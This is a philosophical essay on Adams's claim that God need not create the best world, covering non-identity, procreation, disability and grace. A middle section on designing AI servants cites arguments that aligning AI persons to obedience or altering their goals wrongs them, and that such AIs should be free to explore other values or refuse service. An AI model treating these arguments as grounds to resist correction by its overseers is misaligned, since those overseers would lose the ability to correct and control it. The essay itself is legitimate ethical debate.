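If a creature complains that God broke a rule, Adams answers that the creature would not have existed if God had followed it. Kumar's view conflicts with this answer because he considers that fact about the individual irrelevant. His view has some support, since we do hold people to standards that attach to roles, and a reckless driver can wrong a pedestrian without touching her. But the driver put that particular pedestrian at risk, and she would have been safer if he had slowed down.

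The result also depends on how we describe the type. The child could have had 80 if we describe it as "the child this couple will have", but not if we describe it as "a child conceived with this condition". With God as the maker, the type might be "creature", and creatures in general would have reason to prefer a principle that gives them better lives. A defender of Adams can ask why a creature with a very good life should make a claim on behalf of that type when, under the principle it invokes, it would not have been created. The facts about identity can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether those facts matter. Anyone who accepts Kumar's account has a reason to reject Adams's two conditions.

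Seana Shiffrin's challenge concerns harm. In an example that Vitale recounts, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the comfortably off people of a neighbouring island. He cannot land there or ask their permission, so he drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane, and one breaks a man's arm. The man may be better off overall, but Shiffrin is inclined to think that the donor acted immorally. We may sometimes harm people without their consent to save them from a greater harm, as a rescuer might. Harming them to give them a benefit they did not need is much harder to justify. Creating someone does not save them from a greater harm, and every life involves serious harms, including death. Shiffrin does not conclude that having children is wrong all things considered, but she thinks parents might be liable for some of the burdens they impose, even when the child's life is worth living.

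Vitale replies that this argument implies that almost all parents act wrongly. If life justified less harm than gold does, it could hardly justify the suffering and certain death that come with it. Most people think that parents often do nothing wrong, so they must think that giving someone life can justify a great deal of harm. Vitale thinks it can because the child could not have existed without these harms. We would condemn parents who could have had the very same child without the suffering and death but refused. The man on the island, by contrast, would have existed with his arm intact if the donor had stayed at home. This reply will not persuade the few philosophers who think that having children is usually wrong, but it does show that the gold cubes are a poor model for Case (A).

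Shiffrin's broader point, that one can harm people without leaving them worse off overall, is harder to dismiss. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser notes that such an account can explain how a risky energy policy harms the people whom radiation later injures. He asks whether the account can also show that parents harm a disabled child by conceiving them. It may not, because radiation injures people who were healthy before, whereas the child in Case (A) never had any other condition to lose.

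James Woodward argued in 1986 that the rights of future people should play a larger part in these cases, and criticised both Parfit and Adams. In a 1989 footnote, Adams remained unconvinced that ideas of rights and wronging apply as widely as Woodward claimed. But Woodward's examples persuaded him that we may owe people compensation for harm caused by an act, even if their worthwhile lives would never have begun without it.

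Adams can make this concession without saying that the act wronged them. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard does nothing wrong, but she still owes the owner for the door. Similarly, the parents in Case (A) could owe their child special care because of the frustrations that come with its disability, and they do provide that care. If they had refused to look after the child, they would have wronged it by refusing, and the fact that it owed them its life would not have excused them.

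## If no one is wronged, may makers create whatever they like?

Adams thinks the parents in Case (A) do wrong without wronging their child, so he has to explain why their act is wrong. His explanation must not imply that a God who makes a lesser world also does wrong, but the most obvious explanation does imply this.

### Principle (Q)

That candidate is a principle Adams calls (Q): it is wrong to knowingly create a being less excellent than one could have created. The parents violate (Q) if a child without the disability would have been a more excellent being. But a creator also seems to violate (Q) by making the two moderately happy creatures of world L when it could have made the two splendid creatures of world B. Adams accepts that (Q) implies (P). Anyone applying (Q) to human beings would add "other things being equal", but Adams ignores this clause because it would presumably not excuse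 someone deciding what world to create.

(Q) doesn't imply (P) as directly as Adams suggests, because (Q) is about beings and (P) is about worlds. The best world might contain some unimpressive creatures. Leibniz thought that variety was part of perfection, and remarked that nobody sensible would want a library of a thousand finely bound copies of Virgil. If the best world has goldfish as well as dogs, then according to (Q), read literally, it would be wrong for God to make that world. To get to (P), we have to apply (Q) to whole worlds. Most people who accept (Q) would probably allow this, since it would be odd to object to second-best creatures but not to a second-best world.

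Adams rejects (Q) because of two counterexamples. In Case (B), a man breeds goldfish when he could equally well have bred dogs or pigs, which are more intelligent and capable of higher satisfactions. Hardly anyone thinks he does wrong. In Case (C), a couple decline a drug that would give their future child vastly superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness, and they have a normal child instead. Adams thinks they do nothing wrong and don't necessarily show any weakness of character.

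The goldfish case seems to refute (Q) as it stands. But a critic could restrict (Q) to persons, and the restricted principle would still condemn a creator who made lesser persons than it could have. Case (C) therefore matters more, and Adams is less sure of it. He expects considerable disagreement, and claims only that disapproval of the couple would not be nearly universal, as it would be for the parents in Case (A). This shows that we do not all believe the restricted principle. The principle might still be true, since some people may not disapprove only because they are attached to the kind of child they are used to.

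### Principle (R)

Adams thinks our disapproval in Case (A) rests on a narrower principle, (R), that human beings act wrongly if they knowingly and voluntarily cause the procreation of a human child who is notably deficient in mental or physical capacity compared with normal human beings. The parents in Case (A) violate (R), but the principle does not apply to the goldfish breeder, the couple who decline the drug, or God.

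This is suspiciously convenient, and Adams sees that (R) may look arbitrary unless something more general explains it. He offers a theological explanation, which he calls a very incomplete sketch. God, in his grace, chose to include human beings among his creatures, and has intentions for human life that extend to our children. We belong to God, and our children belong to him much more fundamentally than to us. So we have no right to produce just any being whose life would be pleasant and of some value. Adams's example is a being of very low intelligence, highly specialised for enjoying smells and tastes. If we interfere with our children's genes at all, we should do so only in ways that seem likely to help them share more fully in God's purposes.

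Nothing here implies (P), because the duty is one that creatures owe to God. Similarly, a tenant may not knock down a wall that the landlord is free to remove. Adams does not mention that, on his account, the parents wrong God by failing in what they owe him, even though they wrong no creature, whereas God has no superior to wrong.

Without the theology, (R) depends on what is normal, and that can change. Suppose the drug in Case (C) becomes so popular that after a few generations nearly everyone has superhuman intelligence. A couple who then decline it will have a child much like us, and (R) implies that they act wrongly, because their child will be notably deficient compared with normal human beings. Adams can reply that God's purposes do not change when the average does. A secular defender of (R) needs another fixed standard, such as the capacities a person needs for a full human life.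 Such a minimum need not be arbitrary, but its defender has to explain why falling below it matters if the child is happy and has no complaint.

### Parfit and Savulescu

Parfit's same-number principle avoids this difficulty because it depends only on how well people's lives go. If the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. The couple in Case (A) will have one child whether or not they take the drug. A child conceived without the drug would be happier, so taking it makes the outcome worse, though it injures nobody.

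Adams could accept all of this, since he never denied that L is a worse world than B. The principle only ranks outcomes, and does not imply that it is wrong to bring about the worse one. To explain why the parents act wrongly, we have to add that there is a moral reason not to make outcomes worse. But then the couple in Case (C) have the same kind of reason to take their drug, and God has a reason to make B instead of L, which contains the same number of creatures. The couple might answer that the drug frightens them, or that they want a child they can understand, but an omnipotent creator has fewer excuses. So anyone who explains Case (A) in this way has some reason to accept (P), at least when the numbers are equal. The principle does not cover cases where the numbers differ.

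In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), the philosopher Julian Savulescu defended a stronger view, that couples who can choose among possible children should choose the one they can expect to have the best life. In one example, tests on a couple's two IVF embryos find no difference except that one has a predisposition to asthma. Savulescu thinks the couple should implant the other. He applies the same reasoning to genes unrelated to disease, including any that affect intelligence. He thinks others may try to persuade couples to choose this way but should not force them. In a 2009 paper, he and Guy Kahane stressed that couples can have stronger reasons to choose differently.

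This is close to a version of (Q) for parents, and it reverses Adams's verdict on Case (C) unless the couple have a good enough reason to decline. The asthma example is persuasive, partly because the couple give up nothing by picking the other embryo. But the principle also seems to give a healthy couple a reason to use a stranger's egg or sperm whenever that would probably give them a child with a better life. Few couples think they need an excuse for not doing so. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, conclude the opposite from the literature on disability and enhancement, that parents have no duty to create the children with the best balance of pleasure over pain.

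One could try to compromise by saying that a possible child's better prospects make choosing that child admirable but not obligatory. That would excuse the couple in Case (C). But it would also excuse the parents in Case (A), unless some further reason applies to them, so the compromise does not do what (R) was meant to do.

### Is disability a deficiency?

Disability scholars object to the comparison (R) relies on. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it makes someone unlike most people but does not by itself make their life worse overall. She accepts that disability can involve losses and that many disabled people have a hard time, often because of how others treat them. But many disabled people say they value being disabled, and Barnes thinks we should not dismiss this as making the best of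 a bad situation.

(R) covers physical capacities, so it implies that deaf parents act wrongly if they set out to have a deaf child. In 2002 the *Washington Post* reported on two deaf American women who had done this by choosing a sperm donor with a long family history of deafness. If Barnes is right, deafness is a minority trait and not, as (R) implies, a defect. Parfit's and Savulescu's principles do not clearly imply that the women acted wrongly, because they apply only if a deaf child can expect a worse life than a hearing one.

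An obvious reply to Barnes is that if disability were a mere difference, causing it would not be wrong. She answers that making a non-disabled person disabled is usually wrong for other reasons, since it interferes with that person without consent and forces them through a difficult adjustment. These reasons apply to people who already exist, so they are not an objection to parents choosing which child to conceive.

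Barnes does not extend her claims to intellectual disability, so they do not settle Case (A). Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, has argued that such a life can be a good one and that a person's worth does not depend on intellect. Adams could agree with much of this, since he describes the child as happy on the whole. But he assumes that a severe intellectual disability leaves someone less able to share in God's purposes for human life, and a believer might doubt that. If those purposes are mostly about loving and being loved, the child in Case (A) may fulfil them very well.

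Someone who finds these criticisms convincing could still object that the parents gave their child a limitation because they had become interested in children who have it. This objection to shaping a person to suit one's own wishes does not assume that disability is bad, and it is more pressing when the maker can choose what the person will want.

### Minds designed to enjoy serving

(R) does not cover artificial minds, because they are not the offspring of human parents. Suppose we could build machines that were persons, with the moral standing of human beings, and that wanted nothing more than to do our chores. Creating them seems to meet Adams's two conditions for not wronging them, because the machines would have lives worth living, and a machine with very different desires would presumably have been someone else.

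Steve Petersen defended making such servants in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), when the few philosophers who had discussed the matter mostly saw it as a new form of slavery. His fuller defence, in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), begins with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build a person out of flesh or metal with almost any built-in desires. One button makes an ordinary baby from a couple's DNA, which seems no worse than IVF. Another makes a robot with desires much like ours, and Petersen sees no reason why metal should be worse than flesh. Further buttons make people who crave mathematics, people who love helping everyone, and finally people who get as much pleasure from freshly folded laundry as we get from a good meal. Petersen challenges his critics to say which is the first button we may not press, and why.

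One objection is that the launderer would not be free. Petersen replies that natural selection could eventually give human beings stronger built-in desires for art, science or helping others, and we would not think them less free than us. If the machine made an exact duplicate of one of these people, it would be strange to call the original free and the duplicate unfree. Everyone starts with desires they did not choose, and Petersen thinks the content of those desires makes no difference to freedom. He adds that the launderer must be able to reflect on its desires, and that we must not make it continue if it reasons its way out of loving laundry. If the laundry runs out, he thinks we should bring it clothes that were dirtied unnecessarily.

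Petersen then considers the objection that a life of laundry is poorer than a life of sculpture. He doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, no one would be wronged, because the launderer could not have been the sculptor. He grants that it may be wrong to make the launderer *instead of* the sculptor, because an act can be wrong for producing less well-being even if it harms nobody. But if we can press both buttons, the launderer takes nobody's place. And if it were wrong to add a good life whenever a better one was possible, we should try to prevent the births of animals, and people should stop having children once the machine could make beings with better lives.

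This is the goldfish argument applied to persons, and it works well against (Q). It helps less when a manufacturer has limited parts and electricity and must often choose between making launderers and making sculptors. Petersen also rejects buttons that would make people who long to kill, who will predictably be miserable, or who crave tasks that are dangerous for them. At the end he admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is wrong with the buttons he has defended.

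### Self-respect and autonomy

Schwitzgebel and Garza think they can identify what is wrong in a case from the novelist Douglas Adams, in which a talking cow recommends its own rump to diners and looks forward to being eaten. They object that the cow lacks self-respect, not that it could have been happier. It is the diners' equal, they think, but values its life less than their dinner. They blame its designers, and propose that any AI with human-level moral standing should be able to appreciate its own worth.

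Their case of Robo-Jeeves is closer to ordinary service. He is a robot butler who adopts every preference of his owner, Bertie Wooster. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must too. If Wooster dies, Jeeves must suddenly and radically reorganise his desires, whereas Wooster could lose Jeeves and still want most of what he wanted before.

They find the case of the Sun Probe harder to judge. This conscious spacecraft wakes up wanting to dive into the Sun for science, and three days later it does so ecstatically. Its mission is valuable, and it subordinates itself to nobody in particular. They compare it with a second probe that grows up in a robot family, goes to school, considers other careers, and comes to want the same mission. They think the second probe's choice is more fully its own, and propose that an AI able to reflect on its values should have time and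 opportunity to explore other values.

Adams's reasoning about identity may count against only one of the two proposals. If a lack of self-respect is built into Robo-Jeeves from the start, a self-respecting butler might have been a different individual. But the Sun Probe already exists when it begins its dive. Its makers could have given that same probe years to think, so they cannot excuse themselves by saying that it would otherwise never have existed.

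Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects on grounds of autonomy (roughly, governing oneself). To make the case as favourable to Petersen as he can, he imagines AI servants that are happy, free to leave, never asked to do anything immoral, and willing from their first moment, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. He argues that their autonomy is still impaired in two ways. A willing servant cooks because a human wants to eat and vacuums because a human wants a clean room, so all its desires depend on what humans want. Its makers also disrespect its agency by giving it desires that suit them. Bales concludes that there are strong reasons against making willing servants, though other reasons could outweigh them.

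Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relations with others. Petersen's duplicate argument assumes the opposite, that two people who are exactly alike now must be equally autonomous. Bales supports his view with a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, until the dean has Beth hypnotised to be just like Ann. Most people would say that Beth is now less autonomous than Ann. But the dean overrode a character Beth already had, whereas the servant had no earlier character to override.

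Bales also replies to the claim that making the servant leaves nobody worse off. A husband may do wrong by secretly changing his wife's restaurant order to something healthier, even if she is no worse off. But Adams already accepts that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off, and the wife, unlike the servant, could have had what she ordered.

Bales's other example, from Gregory Kavka, is a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. They plainly act wrongly, even if the child would rather be a slave than never have existed. Bales explains this with Smolkin's view that we wrong people if we create them with lives that lack a central good needed to flourish, such as autonomy. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) uses a similar example of parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give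 it nine happy years and then painlessly kill it to save money.

These cases are less like Petersen's than they appear. Parents who sell or kill a child do something terrible to a child who already exists, and they could have refused to do it, whereas the maker of a willing servant may never do anything to it after creating it. Smolkin's view would apply to the servant too, but it conflicts with Adams's two conditions, and the example of the slave child does not show whether Smolkin or Adams is right.

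### What besides wronging could forbid it?

A concern for overall happiness is unlikely to rule out creating delighted AI servants. Schwitzgebel concedes that a world full of them would probably be good by classical utilitarian standards. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2024) describes a case in which utilitarian reasoning could make creating servants obligatory, because a thousand synthetic servants would free billions of people from drudgery.

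Schwitzgebel's own argument does not depend on anyone being wronged. He asks us to imagine a being that does not recognise its own worth, and then to change it as little as possible so that it does. He expects us to find the world better for the change, whatever its further effects, though he admits that this is only an appeal to intuition. But if it is wrong to create a being without self-respect simply because a being with it would be better, the argument relies on (Q), and it would be wrong to create goldfish too, since they also lack self-respect.

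The objection is more plausible if it concerns a mismatch within a single being. A goldfish cannot understand its own worth, but its other capacities don't call for that understanding. Robo-Jeeves can understand nearly everything else, yet his designers made him not care about his own worth. A principle against making such minds would not condemn the goldfish breeder or the couple who decline the superhuman drug. It would not imply (P), because God could fill a lesser world with creatures who respect themselves. It could even apply to God without creating a problem for believers. Bales doubts that a god who designed him would have impaired his autonomy by doing so, because he thinks a maker can choose a creature's goals with its flourishing in mind and leave it free to decide how to pursue them.

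The mismatch principle would not rule out everything Petersen defends. Schwitzgebel describes a man named Cam who has cleaned a university cafeteria since the 1980s because he likes the job, and who spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. Cam does not treat his own interests as less important than anyone else's. A machine could love doing laundry as Cam likes his work, yet refuse to do it for someone who mistreated the machine. Bales would still object if its makers had given it this love for their own convenience, but the mismatch principle would not rule this out if the machine valued itself properly.

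Petersen's defence also assumes that the servant wants to serve from the moment it exists, but a trained AI might not. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company that builds Emma, a conscious emulation of a human brain, and spends millions of subjective years erasing her memories and altering her goals until she is obedient. If Emma is already someone when this begins, the company wrongs her in familiar ways and cannot appeal to the non-identity problem. But *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) points out that AI systems do not exist without training, so training is not straightforwardly the alteration of a being with moral standing. Whether training wrongs anyone therefore depends largely on when in the process such a being first exists.

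The makers' motives also matter. Emma's company creates her to be useful and has no plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her own sake, and the paper gives this as one reason why the company wrongs her by creating her. The parents in Case (A) have better motives, since they want a child to love. According to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski objects to designing servile beings because it shows the vice of manipulativeness. Chomanski accepts that making artificial servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral, but he does not think the criminal law should forbid it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. One could also object to the character of a God who knowingly made less than the best.

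## Does choosing lesser creatures show a flaw of character, or grace?

People can act badly without injuring anyone. Suppose a gifted cook with a full pantry serves her guests a plain stew because she cannot bear to see them eat well. They have no right to anything better, and they enjoy the meal, but her motive is ugly. In Section III of his paper, Adams asks whether a creator who knowingly makes a lesser world must have some fault of this kind. He grants that a perfectly good agent must not only avoid wrongs and unkindness but also be noble, generous, high-minded and free from envy.

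Envy is on the list because of Plato's *Timaeus* (29E–30A), in which a divine craftsman puts the world in order. The craftsman is good, and a good being does not begrudge anything its goodness, so he wants everything to be as much like himself as possible. Adams takes Plato to hold that only a defect of character could lead a creator to make a world less good than he could have made.

The charge of envy fits Plato's craftsman better than it fits a God who creates from nothing. The craftsman works on existing disorderly material, and he could begrudge it the order he could give. If God makes world L, with the moderately happy *a* and *b*, instead of the best world B, the splendid *c* and *d* never exist, so God cannot envy them. A creator might still avoid making splendid creatures because he feared rivals, and that would be a fault. But Adams has to describe only one other motive that could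 lead a perfectly good agent to make L, and he proposes grace.

### What Adams means by grace

Adams first defines grace as a disposition to love that does not depend on merit, so gracious people do not worry about whether those they love are worthy of their love.

Adams immediately suggests a better wording. His first could describe someone blind to what the beloved is like. In the second, the gracious person sees what is valuable in the beloved but does not worry about whether someone else would have offered more. For example, a man may love his wife partly for her wit without looking for wittier women. Adams says that Jews and Christians typically regard grace as a virtue that God has and human beings ought to have.

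Adams holds that God could have made the best possible creatures and still have been gracious, as long as God did not choose them because they were the best. He does not claim that a gracious God would prefer imperfect creatures. He concludes that nothing in God's character would require God to pick the best creatures available, and that a gracious God "might well" pick others.

Adams returned to the subject in a chapter of *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), where he identifies the Good with God and holds that finite things are excellent by resembling God. On that theory, it would be hard to understand how anyone could love something without seeing any good in it, so the second wording suits the later book better than the first. The theory also makes grace more surprising, because one might expect a being who is goodness itself to love each thing exactly as much as it deserves.

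### Psalm 8 and gratitude

Adams accepts that grace is not part of everyone's moral ideal, and says it was not part of Plato's. He argues that it is part of the Judeo-Christian ideal because of how believers talk about their own existence. They thank God for their lives as for an undeserved personal favour, and do not normally praise God's good judgment in creating them. Religious writers often play down what human beings are worth apart from God's love, and express surprise that God cares about them. In Psalm 8, the psalmist looks at the moon and stars and asks, "What is man that thou art mindful of him". Adams finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that God made us because leaving us out would have spoiled the best possible state of affairs.

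Adams sums up the typical attitude in a short speech by an imaginary believer, who is glad that he and other people exist and thanks God for both. The believer supposes there could be more excellent creatures than us, but thinks God created and loves us anyway. He adds that this attitude need not be complacent, because the life the believer gladly accepts may include a struggle against evils.

The psalm is weaker evidence than the gratitude. Someone who accepts (P) can be just as surprised that God cares for human beings, since the best world might have to include some unimpressive creatures. The psalmist also says that God made man little less than God and crowned him with glory, which is not obviously a low estimate of human beings.

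Gratitude is harder for a defender of (P) to explain. If God had to make the best world and we are part of it, it is unclear what favour God did us. Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed report a dispute about this in their literature survey, *God and Possible Worlds*. William Rowe argued in 2004 that if there is a best world, God is not free to refrain from choosing it, so thanks and praise would be out of place. Thomas Senor replied in 2008 that we can properly thank God for what God has done, even if God could not have done otherwise. Senor may be right, since passengers thank a bus driver who would have driven the route without them. But they do not thank the driver for a personal favour, and Adams thinks believers see their existence as a personal favour from God.

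All this concerns what believers feel and say, and they could be mistaken. That matters less for Adams's purpose than it otherwise might, because he claims only that rejecting (P) is consistent with the ethics of their tradition.

### Must the recipients be undeserving?

Gale (1998), in *R. M. Adams’s Theodicy of Grace*, asks how much the appeal to grace could excuse. He thinks it might well succeed if God's creatures are merely less beautiful, athletic or intelligent than others he could have made. But when we call people undeserving, we usually mean that they have freely done something wrong, so Gale considers a more ambitious version of the appeal, whether or not Adams intended it. In this version, grace also excuses God for creating people who behave worse than others he could have made.

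It is difficult to see God's choice of lesser creatures as grace, because nobody has done anything yet when God decides whom to create. A football coach can send in a player who has skipped practice, but people who don't yet exist are neither deserving nor undeserving. To show grace to future wrongdoers, God would have to know in advance what they will do. Gale compares this to parents who leave out cookies for their children, knowing that the children will lie to their teacher that day. Philosophers call the knowledge God would need *middle knowledge*, which is knowledge of what each possible free person would freely do if God created them.

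Gale argues that this kind of grace is impossible whether or not God has middle knowledge:

1. If God lacks it, creating free people is a gamble, and God cannot knowingly favour those who will turn out to be undeserving.
2. If God has it, then by choosing whom to create God causes everything they do. So they are not free, and people who are not free cannot be undeserving.

To support the second step, Gale imagines a machine with a button that starts a random process, such as the decay of a radioactive element. Depending on the outcome, a gun may fire and kill an innocent person. Someone who unknowingly bumps into the button is blameless, and Gale says they have not caused the death in the sense of "cause" that matters for moral and legal responsibility. But someone who knows by extrasensory perception that pressing the button would lead to the death, and presses it for that purpose, has caused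 the death despite the intervening random process.

This shows that foreknowledge can make the person at the button responsible, but not that anyone in between is unfree. If you lend your brother your car knowing that he will speed, you may share the blame, but he still speeds freely. Gale recognises that his example has no free choice in between, and he defends the stronger claim at length in a 1991 book.

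Adams is more vulnerable to the first step, because he had argued in 1977 that God could not have middle knowledge of free choices. But his definition of grace does not require such knowledge. A couple who resolve to love their child however it turns out are gracious before they know anything about the child, and they would have been gracious even if it had become a saint. Gale rejects this kind of reply, arguing that if God can be gracious to the deserving too, there is nothing especially valuable about being gracious to the undeserving. Adams could accept this, since he explicitly says that God could have been gracious in choosing the best possible creatures. Gale's argument seems to refute a theodicy that Adams did not offer, while leaving Adams's case against (P) mostly intact.

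The first half of that case is harder to defend if God lacks middle knowledge. Basinger points out that such a God normally cannot know, before deciding how to treat someone, whether that person's life will be worth living on the whole. God could then guarantee worthwhile lives only by making up for bad lives later, perhaps in an afterlife, or by creating creatures without free will.

### Loving someone and treating them well

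Basinger's own objection to the appeal to grace is that Adams confuses the reasons for loving someone with the way one should treat them. A gracious parent can love a disabled child as much as any other, but it does not follow that the parent may give the child a worse life than the child could have had. Good parents do everything they can to help a child with problems, and Basinger thinks a perfectly good God would do the same for us. According to Kraay and colleagues, he had called this appeal perverse in an earlier paper, from 1983.

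Basinger is right about parents, but the parent in his example already has the child, whereas (P) is about whom to create. If *a* can exist only in L, God could not have helped *a* by making B. Basinger also shifts from the excellence of creatures, which Adams discusses in Section III, to the quality of their lives. These do not always go together. A goldfish is a less excellent creature than a dog, but it may have as good a life as any goldfish could.

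The objection does apply to the complaint that Section II leaves unanswered, that God could have given *a* 70 instead of 60 without making *b* worse off. Grace might explain why God loves *a* despite *a*'s modest gifts, but not why God withheld the other 10.

William Hasker defended the appeal to grace against Basinger in 1984. By Basinger's account, Hasker argued largely from the implications of Basinger's alternative. If God must do everything possible to make each person's life go well, believers have to say that God could not have prevented the fever that left Helen Keller blind and deaf without taking away someone's freedom or disrupting the natural laws that free choice depends on. Hasker found this very unlikely, because God could have left her with slightly impaired hearing and nobody would have noticed the intervention. Hasker thought it better to admit that God, in pursuing an overall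 plan for the world, permits a great deal of evil that serves no greater good.

Basinger replied that God can be justified in permitting an evil that produces no greater good, if it is a by-product of conditions worth having, in which people can make meaningful choices and grow morally and emotionally. He conceded that this will not always explain why God failed to step in, but he thought Hasker had the heavier burden. People generally believe they should do what they can for others, especially for children they have brought into the world, and Basinger asked why anyone should want to worship a God who seems to have lower standards. He also allowed that a believer need not side with him over Adams.

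Hasker's point about the fever is good, but grace does not seem to be the reason. A love that does not depend on merit might explain why God created Keller rather than someone more gifted, but it could hardly explain why God let her catch the fever.

### Creatures and worlds

Grover thinks what Adams says about grace is arguably correct but irrelevant, because grace is an attitude towards creatures and God is choosing between worlds. God could be gracious to the world only if it were a person, which Jews and Christians do not usually believe.

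Adams could connect the two if the best world had to contain the best creatures. But the best world might contain unimpressive creatures, which is also why principle (Q) does not lead directly to (P). Grover thinks it is unclear whether that world would contain even one of the best creatures, or whether there could be a best possible creature at all. Leibniz denied that there could be, though he believed in a best possible world. He judged worlds by features of the whole, such as how much variety and simplicity they combine. In his account, God first wills each good thing in proportion to its goodness. But many good things cannot exist together, so God's final decision is about entire worlds. Grover grants that the first stage conflicts with grace, but thinks the final decision leaves as much room for grace as there is on any other account.

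A serious objection to Section III, as written, is that God could have grace in Adams's sense and still be bound by (P). A choirmaster may be fond of singers without caring how talented they are, and still pick the group that sounds best together. Similarly, God could love every mediocre creature in B graciously, and still choose B because it is the most harmonious world.

Grover goes too far, however, in calling grace irrelevant. Choosing a world also means choosing creatures, because God cannot create *a* and *b* without making a world that contains them. If they do not exist in B, a God who wants to create and love them has to make some other world. But this wish is more than grace, because a God who loves without regard to merit need not want *a* and *b* in particular.

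Grover agrees with Adams about the Bible. In Genesis, God finds everything he has made very good, but the writer does not say it was the best. Grover thinks the question of whether God must create the best comes from philosophers' ideas about a metaphysically perfect being and does not arise for the biblical writers.

### Permission and reasons

Adams might be claiming that grace *permits* God to make L, because ignoring comparative merit does not in itself show a bad character. Or he might be claiming that grace gives God a *reason* to make L. Section III mostly supports the first claim.

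Several critics have argued that grace does not favour lesser creatures. According to Repetti, Jerome Weinstock objected in 1975 that God would have been just as gracious in giving undeserved life to superior beings. Adams had already said this, so it does not refute him. But Muhammadi and Alizamani (2024) build on the same point in *Evaluating Robert Adams' View on the Non-Necessity of Creating the BEST*. They argue that if grace is neutral between worlds, God cannot entirely disregard merit in choosing one, and merit favours the best. Rowe likewise held that grace cannot give God a reason to select a lesser world. Kraay lists Mark L. Thomas (1996) among the critics who reject either Adams's understanding of grace or his use of it in this argument.

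The neutrality argument works if grace is one consideration among others and favors neither choice, as when an employer who likes two applicants equally hires the more skilled one. But Adams's second wording suggests that gracious people see what is valuable in the one they love and do not weigh it against what someone else would have offered. Suppose a couple could adopt either of two children and learn that one is cleverer. They might choose the other, and most of us would not think less of them. What they value in the child they chose is reason enough, and they do not count the other's cleverness against it. If God is like this, God has a reason to make *a* and *b*, because they would be good creatures with good lives, and *c*'s superior merit does not count against making them.

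That is a fair defence of the claim about permission, at least as far as merit is concerned. It does not give God a reason to *prefer* L. It also does not address any reason other than merit that God has to make B, such as the harmony of the whole.

To explain why God might prefer L, Adams can return to his suggestion in Section II that God might want to create and love all of a certain group of creatures. Kraay doubts that love could provide this reason. Theists often hold that God loves everyone equally. If God can love merely possible people at all, presumably God loves *c* and *d* as much as *a* and *b*, so love gives no reason to prefer L. Perhaps God simply prefers *a* and *b*, for no further reason. Kraay accepts that human beings can sensibly act on such preferences, as when he would rather watch a silly action movie than Fellini, but God is supposed to choose worlds perfectly, and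 nobody expects Kraay to choose films that way. Kraay adds that God's tie to *a* and *b* must be special enough to justify creating L, but not so valuable that it makes L the best world.

Adams can probably answer the last point. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons could have done far more good by giving the money to a malaria charity. Many people think his love justifies his choice without making the lessons the better outcome. A reason can count in favor of a choice without making its result more valuable.

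Equal love is a harder problem for Adams. He could say that God has the same loving reason to make any of these creatures, cannot put them all in one world, and so may choose freely among them. But B is still the better world, and a defender of (P) will ask why that does not settle the choice. Adams can answer only that a good agent need not always treat the greater good as decisive, an assumption he already made when he set utilitarianism aside. Rowe and Erik Wielenberg think that even if he is right, a God who passed over the better world could have been better.

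## Can a creator who does no wrong still fall short of perfect goodness?

A person can be blameless and still less good than someone else. Suppose Ruth keeps her promises and is kind to everyone she meets. Naomi does the same and also spends her Saturdays teaching adults to read. Ruth does nothing wrong and has no obvious vice, but most people would say Naomi is the better person. Philip Quinn and William Rowe thought the God Adams describes is in Ruth's position.

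Quinn made this objection in 1982, and Rowe developed it over the next two decades. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rowe grants for the sake of argument that God breaks no obligation by making a lesser world. But some good acts go beyond duty (philosophers call them supererogatory), and someone who performs such an act can be morally better than someone who does not. Rowe thinks the same is true of creators. The maker of the best world, B, would be better than the maker of the lesser world, L, even if neither did anything wrong. The maker of L would then be surpassable, meaning that a better being is possible. The argument runs as follows:

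1. God knowingly makes L, although God could have made the better world B.
2. There could have been a creator with the same power and knowledge who made B.
3. A creator who knowingly makes a better world is morally better than one who knowingly makes a worse world.
4. So there could have been a being morally better than the God who makes L.
5. No being could be morally better than a perfectly good one.
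6. Therefore the God who makes L is not perfectly good.

Adams has to allow for step 1, since he claims that a perfectly good God could do this. Step 5 is part of the usual idea of perfect goodness. Step 2 does not require a second omnipotent creator, though it may look odd because most theists think there could be only one. Rowe (2002) says in *Can God be Free?* that God himself would have been better if he had made a better world.

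Step 3 is the disputed one, because it infers a better agent from a better product. Rowe says many people will find a principle of this kind plausible, "if not self-evident". Kraay divides a similar principle into two claims, both of which assume that other things are equal. The first is that if a creator could have made a better world, its act of creation could have been better. The second is that if its act could have been better, so could the creator. A defender of Adams can deny either claim.

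### From a better world to a better creator

We often don't judge how good people are by their results. A surgeon in a well-equipped hospital saves more patients than an equally devoted surgeon in a war zone, but we don't think she is a better person for it. An omnipotent God can't be excused in this way, because he has whatever resources he wants and knows exactly how each world would turn out.

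A more promising reply starts from an account of moral worth that Lebens and Tuggy (2019) defend for other purposes in *Dormant Dispositions, Agent Value, and the Trinity*. They hold that an agent's moral stature depends only on dispositions to act freely and intentionally in praiseworthy ways. Their example is Raoul Wallenberg, the Swedish diplomat who saved many Jewish lives during the Holocaust. They argue that if his courage was fully formed before the Holocaust began, acting on it was immensely valuable but did not make him a better person.

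Suppose God's character would allow him to create either L or the better world, B. He has the same dispositions whichever he creates, so on this account he is no better if he creates B. Rowe could answer that a better character would rule out creating L. That may be true, but it is a claim about which characters are best, and it does not follow simply from B being the better world.

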